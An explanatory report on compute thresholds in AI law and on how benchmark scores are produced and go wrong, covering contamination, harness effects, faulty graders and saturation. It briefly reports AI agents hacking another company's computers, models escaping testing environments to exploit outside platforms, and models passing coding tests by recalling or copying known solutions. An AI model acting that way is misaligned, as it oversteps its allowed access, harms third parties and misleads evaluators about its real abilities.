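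That comparison is partly about size, while the legal thresholds are based on compute. But Falcon, the weaker model, also used about five times as much compute. By the formula from the previous section, training its 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while training the 8 billion parameters of Meta's smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10^23. A threshold of 10^24 would have flagged Falcon and missed the better model.

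DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a more troubling case for the EU. Its base model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If reasoning training added about a fifth, the total was around 4 × 10^24, less than half the EU's threshold. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks.

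| Model | Line | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10^25 (EU) | Miss: close to o1 on reasoning tests, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GPT-5 | Any line between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 | Miss: stronger than GPT-4.5, probably with less compute |
| Falcon 180B | 10^24 (hypothetical) | False alarm: weaker than a model that used a fifth of the compute |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10^25 (EU) | False alarm by 2026: still above the line, but far behind the most advanced models |

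Supporters can reply that a first filter only has to catch most of the leading models, and that exceptions may be temporary. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, for example, predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. This argument is a good defence of the EU's rule, because the Commission can designate models that the filter misses. It is a weaker defence of California's rule, because a model below the threshold there gets no further review, however well it performs.

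Hooker also objects that training compute leaves out much of what makes a system capable. The laws partly address this by counting compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but neither the EU nor California counts inference compute or the other gains from outside the model described in the previous section. A training threshold could hardly include those gains, since a user may add them years later. To measure them, a regulator would have to test the system as people use it.

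Her broader complaint is that compute is not the same as risk, and that small models already do harm. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so. A year later he signed a less strict bill, SB 53, which also has a threshold of 10^26. Defenders of these thresholds usually reply that they are meant for catastrophic risks from general-purpose models, and that other laws can deal with fraud, discrimination or fake images whatever the size of the model. That is reasonable for everyday harms, but a specialised model of DNA or proteins might help someone make a weapon with far less compute, and neither the EU's threshold nor California's applies to models that are not general-purpose. Biden's separate threshold of 10^23 was an attempt to cover these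 biological models.

Developers can also aim just below a threshold. A substantial cut in compute would reduce capability if methods stayed the same, as Heim and Koessler rightly argue, but a small cut would make little difference because scaling curves are smooth. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would be practically indistinguishable from one trained with slightly more than 10^25, but only the second would carry the legal presumption. The Commission could designate the smaller model anyway. In California, the best protection is the high cost of 10^26 operations, because a company that can pay for nearly that many is probably large enough to have crossed the threshold with another model.

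Crossing the compute threshold does not guarantee that the law will cover an incident involving the model. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the hack by OpenAI's AI agents in the summer of 2026. The compute threshold may not have been the reason. According to the National Law Review, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident when it results in death or bodily injury, and a break-in to another company's computers may injure no one.

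### How a fixed line ages

As training methods improve, a capability that once required compute above the threshold becomes available below it. Let C be the compute a model needed, T the threshold and g the factor by which the compute needed for the same result falls each year. The number of years until that result fits under the threshold is

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g).

Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 3.8 times the EU's threshold of 10^25. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that good can be trained below the threshold after about 15 months. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, so another company could have matched it without reaching the threshold by October 2025. At sixfold a year, the wait is about nine months. Among the estimates in the previous section, Patel and Han's 1.57-fold gives about three years, and MIRI's 60-fold gives four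 months.

This suggests lowering the threshold over time. But the largest training runs keep growing, so more models pass a fixed threshold even as they fall behind the leaders. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified over 30 models that it believed were above 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. If the EU wants to concentrate on a handful of leading models, it will have to raise the threshold.

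The AI Act allows the threshold to be raised or lowered. It requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they make a given capability possible with less compute. More efficient hardware may be a reason to raise it, because smaller companies can then afford 10^25 operations. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is also a reason to raise it, since the definition compares a model with the most advanced ones of the day. Someone worried about a fixed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, would rather lower the threshold, because the danger stays the same however much the newest models improve.

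Lowering the threshold has a practical limit. EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, keeping the threshold at the same level of capability for three years would mean dividing it by 27, to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is only slightly more than OpenAI used for GPT-3. At the rental price above, that much compute would cost about half a million dollars, so the rule would cover many of the small developers that a compute threshold is supposed to spare.

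Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with one that changes as the field advances, and combining compute with other indicators of risk. Kumar and Manning's forecasts partly support the first idea. They find that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would be a manageable workload for regulators, but models would stop being covered simply because someone else had trained a larger one.

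### The American dispute over 10^25

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed federal rules with a lower compute threshold than California's. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to publish risk reports at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. A government agency could block models that pose unacceptable risk. Anthropic wants officials to review the criteria at least once a year because the compute needed to train a dangerous model will probably fall.

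David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had again called for federal legislation. Sacks warned that the threshold would burden smaller firms and independent developers, while rich laboratories could easily absorb the expense, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, but cites no source.

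The argument had already come up in October 2025, in an exchange covered by The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks accused Anthropic of promoting regulation that damaged start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone.

Sacks's objection is reasonable if compute is the only test. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, and many companies that could pay for one would struggle to pay for regular audits too. But Anthropic's June proposal would exempt such a company unless it also met the revenue or spending test. EconoTimes mentions neither test in its account of his remarks. If the current proposal keeps them, his objection mostly concerns indirect costs, such as those to a start-up that builds on a larger company's model or one that grows enough to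 meet either test.

Around the same time, Sam McCandlish, another founder of Anthropic, reportedly said that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders cannot check this secondhand statement without training figures for each model. It does not necessarily contradict the figure of 10^27, since other companies may train larger models and people may count compute differently.

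If McCandlish is right, his statement is stronger evidence against California's and New York's threshold than against Anthropic's. For most of a year, Anthropic, a leading developer, would have been releasing models trained with too little compute to count as frontier models under either state's definition. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer because of a single larger model, but the duties attached to each new frontier model would not apply to its other models. A threshold of 10^25 operations would be more likely to cover those models, though it would still have missed DeepSeek-R1.

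### Thresholds based on companies, capabilities and use

Mondaq's *California releases comprehensive report for AI governance* reports that the 2025 California panel distinguished four kinds of threshold, based on a company's size, a model's training cost, its capabilities, and its impact. Most real proposals combine different kinds, as SB 53 does with compute and revenue.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies. They suggest a trigger such as annual spending on AI research, for example $1 billion. They argue that much of the danger depends on how a company behaves across all its work, including how well it guards its secrets and how it uses models that it never releases. A company-level rule would cover all of this without requiring a count of the FLOP used to train each model, and it would not need an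 update every time training became more efficient.

Whether a rule measures revenue or research spending affects which developers it covers. Suppose a laboratory raises $3 billion from investors, spends $1.2 billion a year on research and sells nothing. California would not count it as a large developer, because it has no revenue. Anthropic's alternative test of research spending would cover it if it trained a model above 10^25 operations. Neither test would cover a small company that cheaply distilled a dangerous model from a larger one, which is the main weakness of any rule based on size.

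A capability threshold is closer to what lawmakers care about. Anthropic wants to move to one eventually, and the EU's test is already about capability, with compute only as evidence. A proposed ballot initiative published by California's attorney general, *AI Worker Protection*, would go further by having a commission set a "Frontier Capability Threshold" at the level where systems pose a material risk of harms such as mass job losses or loss of human control. The text calls for objective, measurable criteria but leaves the commission to find them, which is the hardest part. Someone also has to test a model to find out whether it has crossed the threshold, and a poor result does not prove that it hasn't. Testing every model would be expensive, so a capability rule still needs a cheap way to decide which ones to test first, and compute is the obvious candidate.

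Regulators can also reserve capability or risk tests for the most drastic measures. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in 2026 under which a court could halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* A regulator could meet this demanding standard only with good evidence about the particular model.

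Thresholds based on use, such as the EU's presumption about 10,000 business users, would capture exposure. But user numbers are available only after release, and some recent failures happened during testing, when a model may have no customers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

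California has not yet settled how widely to apply the rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. In November 2026, Newsom's expert panel recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies. If legislators agree, some basic duties would no longer depend on a compute threshold. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel also wants large developers to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency, so the state would still have to define "large".

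## How a benchmark score is produced and where it goes wrong

A regulator who wants a threshold based on capability rather than compute will usually turn to benchmark scores. To produce and interpret a score, someone has to name a property, choose tasks that should reveal it, decide what software and how much computing the model gets, run the test, grade the answers, average the grades and claim that the result shows something about the model. A mistake at any of these steps can change the score or its meaning, and nobody can detect the mistake from the score alone.

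### Naming the property

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. To see how carefully researchers deal with it, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models. About 78% of these papers defined the property they tested, but 48% of those definitions were contested, either because researchers use several definitions or because no clear one exists, as with "harmlessness", so only about four in ten benchmarks started from a widely accepted definition.

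In addition, 61% of the benchmarks tested a property made up of several abilities. GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, is a mild case. Its makers describe it as a probe of informal reasoning, but they also say that its difficulty comes partly from reading comprehension, and a model can lose marks through an arithmetic error. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but a GSM8K score is much weaker evidence that a model is good at logic.

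These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran the tests themselves, putting 53 models through 56 benchmarks. They borrowed two ideas from the social sciences. Tests of the same property should rank models in a similar order (convergent validity), and tests of different properties should agree less (discriminant validity). They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation:

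ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. If one test puts five models in the order A, B, C, D, E and another in the order B, A, C, E, D, four models each move by one place, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. ρ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings.

The team set aside eight benchmarks with unusable results and compared the other 48. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as closely as with each other, so the two labels may not describe separate abilities. Tests of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content often showed little agreement with other tests of the same thing, and some pairs ranked models in roughly opposite orders.

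The team then repeated the comparison question by question, using the ability curve from the first section with its slope fixed:

P = σ(θ − b).

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted the curve once with a single ability θ per model and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate abilities improved predictions by only 0.011 for reasoning and knowledge, but by 0.062 for refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests). Over-refusal tests were designed to catch what refusal tests miss, so the method found a difference where one was expected.

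The study's best example is BBQ, a test of social bias. One question describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it misreads the passage. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, points out that a biased model can also pass if it recognizes the trick question, according to TecnoAndroid. The rankings support his point, since BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish for a new commercial model.

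The result does not prove that BBQ measures only reasoning. The other bias tests correlate so weakly with one another that reasoning tests could easily correlate more strongly with BBQ than they do. Desai and colleagues also did not control for the general ability that helps a model on nearly every test. They accept that bias may consist of several unrelated things, in which case a weak correlation between bias tests would not be evidence of a bad test. Still, a right answer to the gym question probably doesn't show that a model is unbiased.

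### Choosing the tasks

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of all the tasks its makers could have used. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12% of benchmarks relied entirely on material that was easy to get, and another 27% did so in part. This can subtly bias the results. AIME, a mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model can do well on AIME and still fail when the numbers are large.

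Developers can easily train models on material that is easy for testers to get. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 public software projects. The model receives a real bug report and the code as it was at the time, and has to write a fix, which hidden tests then check. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress in coding.

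Contamination occurs when a model has seen test questions or answers during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. When a model's answers seemed to show extensive knowledge of a task, another model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task after seeing a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem and its solution when given only the task's identification number.

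A model can use this knowledge to pass tests that it otherwise could not. One task's hidden tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting them. The audit is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it did not measure how many points this added to any model's score.

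Contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith. Bean and colleagues note that once a benchmark is popular, researchers keep the methods that do well on it, which has much the same effect as training on the questions. They recommend keeping some questions secret. Epoch AI does this with FrontierMath, a set of 338 very hard mathematics problems, of which it has published only 12. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

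### Setting the harness and the budget

A model takes a test inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and controls whether it can try again. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model received two different scores on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

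ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses its Standard harness for every company's models. With this harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features the developer built for its own model. With Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the record when it gets long, a step OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

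| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

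The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. More reasoning made the runs cheaper in most cases, probably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and, once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, dropped the oldest part of the record too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC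 Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that the effect is large.

Both harnesses are reasonable, since someone comparing two companies' models needs the same conditions for both, while a buyer wants to know how a model performs with the features that come with it. But comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that it made this mistake too. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still an eightfold improvement.

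The budget has a similar effect. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. Whether the tester counts that as 10% or 65% depends on the rules of the test and on whether anyone can recognise the right answer among the ten. For example, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that the announcements of OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini each included one FrontierMath score of 10% or less and another of 25% or more, and that outsiders did not know what extra computing or tools were used for the higher ones.

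Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has proposed reporting performance against inference compute instead of giving a single score. Suppose one model scores 60% with $1 of compute per task and 65% with $100, while another scores 40% and 85%. The first model is better at the low budget and the second at the high one, which a single score wouldn't show. The curve also helps in judging danger. If performance is still rising at the largest budget tested, someone with more money could get better results from the model than the testers did.

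ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* already connects the points for one model at different levels of reasoning, and Epoch AI publishes its FrontierMath budget of a million tokens per problem. Astra's results show that a curve alone is not enough, because the model would have a different curve for each harness.

### Grading the answers

Most benchmarks are graded automatically, and 81% of those in the review by Bean and colleagues check at least some answers for an exact match with a key. Exact matching can reject correct answers. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes a grader that marks "4.00" wrong because the key is "4".

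The hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified had subtler faults. OpenAI had at least six engineers check each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one set of tests failed unless the solution included a function called "get_annotation", a name the task never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the task did not mention. For example, one bug report describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three.

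In total, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks had such faults. If the rest were sound, a model that fixed every bug correctly but never guessed the hidden demands would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the gap to 100% may have come from faulty tasks rather than the models' lack of ability.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and others checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

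The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By one count, 249 of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken, which leaves 482 sound ones. A score of 80.3% requires passing 587 tasks, so even a model that solved every sound task must have passed at least 105 broken ones. If only 200 tasks were broken, as a lower count found, it must have passed at least 56. Some of those passes may have been deserved, since a model can guess an unstated requirement, but others may not have been. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

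Tasks written by experts can also have high error rates. Mathematicians wrote and reviewed the FrontierMath problems, and Epoch AI estimated from a second check of a random sample that about 1 in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The version published in June corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all. Mathematicians had evidently missed many errors that AI systems could help find, so other benchmarks checked only by people may also contain more errors than their makers believe.

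Long answers can't be graded by exact matching, so testers often use another language model as the grader. Desai and colleagues found that this affects the rankings. In their estimates, sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as testing the same property did (0.275 against 0.138). When they classified formats only by whether a language model did the grading, the effect of format rose to 0.526, and testing the same property no longer predicted greater agreement. Two benchmarks that test different things can therefore produce similar rankings because they use the same kind of grader.

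### Averaging the grades

A score is an average over a limited number of questions, so it has a margin of error. For a test with n questions on which a model gets a share p right, the standard error is roughly

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 3.5 points either way. For a score of 50% on 43 problems, the range is about 15 points either way. A lead of a few points on a small benchmark may be luck, but only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

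Averages also hide differences between kinds of question. If w_k is the share of questions in category k and s_k is the score on them, the overall score is

S = Σ w_k s_k.

A category with few questions has a small w_k and hardly affects S, however much it matters to patients. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), published in *BMJ Mental Health*, examines this problem in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 conversations about health. The paper identifies 332 conversations about mental health. About 89 of these (26.8%) concern postpartum depression, 15 (4.5%) suicidal crisis, five (1.5%) eating disorders and three (0.9%) psychosis. If a model went from full marks to zero on all three psychosis conversations, its overall HealthBench score would fall by 0.06 percentage points.

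The researchers compared mental health scores with overall scores in a sample of 500 conversations. The differences ranged from −0.034 to +0.047, or a few points on a 100-point scale, so the overall score was arguably a decent guide to the mental health score. But the mental health score is also an average, in which postpartum depression has six times the weight of suicidal crisis. The researchers want benchmarks to report results by domain and by type of failure. HealthBench would also need many more conversations about psychosis, because a score based on three would mean very little.

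OpenAI has since released a separate test, which its announcement, *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), describes as the work of more than 80 licensed experts. Of the test's 1,215 synthetic conversations, 28.3% (about 344) are emergencies, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. This greatly reduces the problem of small numbers. However, Diario TI warns that OpenAI designed the test, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader and published the results. The mix of topics also differs from what people discuss with ChatGPT, so the average score doesn't measure how often real users get a bad answer.

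### Turning a score into a claim

Only 53% of the papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what they claimed it did, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting. Such comparisons help show whether a result holds outside the test, a property called external validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and even those cannot show how a system performs in an actual job.

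Most testers reach a model through its API, the connection programmers use, but most people use a chatbot app, which may have different instructions and safeguards, so test results may not apply to the app. For a mental health evaluation in August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce, an independent evaluator, special access to study these differences. Transluce also simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions. Newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide. A score based only on the obvious cases would be accurate, but a parent would be wrong to take it as proof that a chatbot was safe for a troubled teenager.

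Testers can avoid some of these errors by limiting what they claim a score shows. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. ARC Prize calls this result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and goals, while the real world is much more open-ended.

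### When a test reaches its ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI completed Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set, on June 30, 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru. Some of the problems would take a specialist several days. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%, which on such a small set means one missed problem. This was about 14 months after Tier 4 was completed and less than three months after it was corrected. OpenAI also reported 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and said these results had reached the limit of what the tests could measure.

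The ability curve P = σ(θ − b) shows why such scores carry so little information. On a test of 43 problems of equal difficulty b, a model with ability θ equal to b gets about 21.5 right on average, and one that is two units better gets about 38, so the test separates them clearly. Two models that are four and six units above b have the same gap in ability, but they get about 42.2 and 42.9, which are too close to reveal the gap reliably. Indexes that combine easy and hard benchmarks can extend the scale, but only while some of the benchmarks remain hard.

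Once a model saturates a benchmark, its score is no longer evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. A model that cannot solve simple hacking exercises probably cannot break into a well-defended network, but if it solves all of them, testers still don't know whether it could. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model had already reached the top of the tests that the company had used to rule out dangerous abilities in earlier models. To decide whether it could do the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers, who said no. They may well have been right, but outsiders have less reason to trust a company's survey of its staff than a test they could repeat.

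Low scores were never perfect evidence of safety either, because a harness as poor as the one that lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score could make a dangerous model look harmless.

In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Epoch AI's benchmarking team discusses why saturation is less alarming than it seems and how AI can speed up the creation of new tests. The team's newer projects include a set of unsolved problems from mathematical research. Contamination is much less of a worry with these problems because nobody can train a model on an answer that does not exist yet. However, each problem works only once, since a published solution can end up in the next model's training data.

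### What benchmarks still do well

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Their results have influenced both funding and research. In 1987, a speech recognition benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA showed that the best AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods, and funding dried up. In 2012, a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled pictures, and researchers turned to deep learning.

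*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) repeats the standard criticisms of benchmarks, including Goodhart's law, overfitting and poor transfer to the real world. Hardt still thinks benchmarks have worked, and asks why. According to Agenda Bookshop's summary of the book, his main answer is that benchmarks contribute to science chiefly by ranking models rather than by measuring any one model.

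Errors in an answer key can distort models' scores without changing their ranking. Suppose model A can solve 80% of a test's problems and model B 70%, but the answer key is wrong for a fifth of the problems, spread evenly. A then scores 64% and B 56%, so both scores are far too low, but A is still ahead. FrontierMath gives some support for this. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that when Epoch AI fixed the errors, scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar.

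This only works if the errors affect all models about equally, but contamination affects them unequally. If B had seen 40% of the problems in training and got all of those right, its score with a correct key would be 82%, ahead of A's 80%. Hardt warns in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that models now train on huge amounts of internet text, so testers cannot know or control what a model has already seen, and this can make rankings invalid.

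Prompts can change rankings too. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier benchmark study. On ten benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.74, but on four where answer format mattered, it was only 0.25. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both studies. Still, they suggest that Hardt's defence works best when everyone runs the test the same way.

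People can also check and correct benchmarks, which they can't do with a general impression that a model seems clever. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench because it could inspect the tasks, tests and solutions, and Epoch AI could fix FrontierMath and score the models again. Koyejo, whose research has exposed many of these faults, says in Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* that benchmarks "serve a real public good" and deserve more scrutiny as they become more important.

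Rankings are most useful to developers, who often only need to know which of two methods works better. A regulator needs to know whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing, and a model's rank doesn't establish that because it only shows how the model compares with others.

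## Capability indexes and task time horizons

Most benchmarks saturate within a few years, and some within months, so no single test covers the whole period from GPT-4 to the models of 2026. Two organisations have tried to build a scale that does. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, times skilled people on a set of tasks and uses those times to estimate the length of task that a model completes half the time. Forecasters use both scales to judge how fast AI is improving, so it matters what an increase on each one means.

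### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, applies the ability curve from the first section to whole benchmarks. It assumes that model m's expected score on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b the slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, the first additional unit of capability raises the score by 23 points to 73%, the second by 15 to 88% and the third by 7 to 95%. With a slope of 2, the first unit raises it from 50% to 88%.

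The formula lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 50% on a hard one. A third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model is two units above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is three units above the easy one. A is one unit above the easy benchmark and B is level with the hard one, which makes B two units more capable than A.

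The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. The researchers set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index uses larger numbers. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two.

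A single number predicts a surprising amount. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains 81% of the variation in results on average. It also predicts METR's time horizons, which the researchers did not use to build the index. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The median for individual benchmarks was 62%. The line is

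horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58).

For GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5, this gives about 4, 108 and 181 minutes, compared with METR's own estimates of about 4, 110 and 137. As another check, *Messier* (2026) fits a similar model to individual tasks instead of average scores, and its ranking of 74 models aligns with the ECI's.

A single index score hides differences in what models are good at. Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite. The score also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty would make it count twice, even though the models had answered no new questions. The index also inherits the faults of the benchmarks it combines, such as wrong answer keys and inconsistent harnesses.

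### The trend since 2024

The most capable models in the paper's data improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A line with one bend fits the data better than a straight line. On the bent line, models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterward, 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI puts the rate since September 2024 at about 14 points a year on the published scale.

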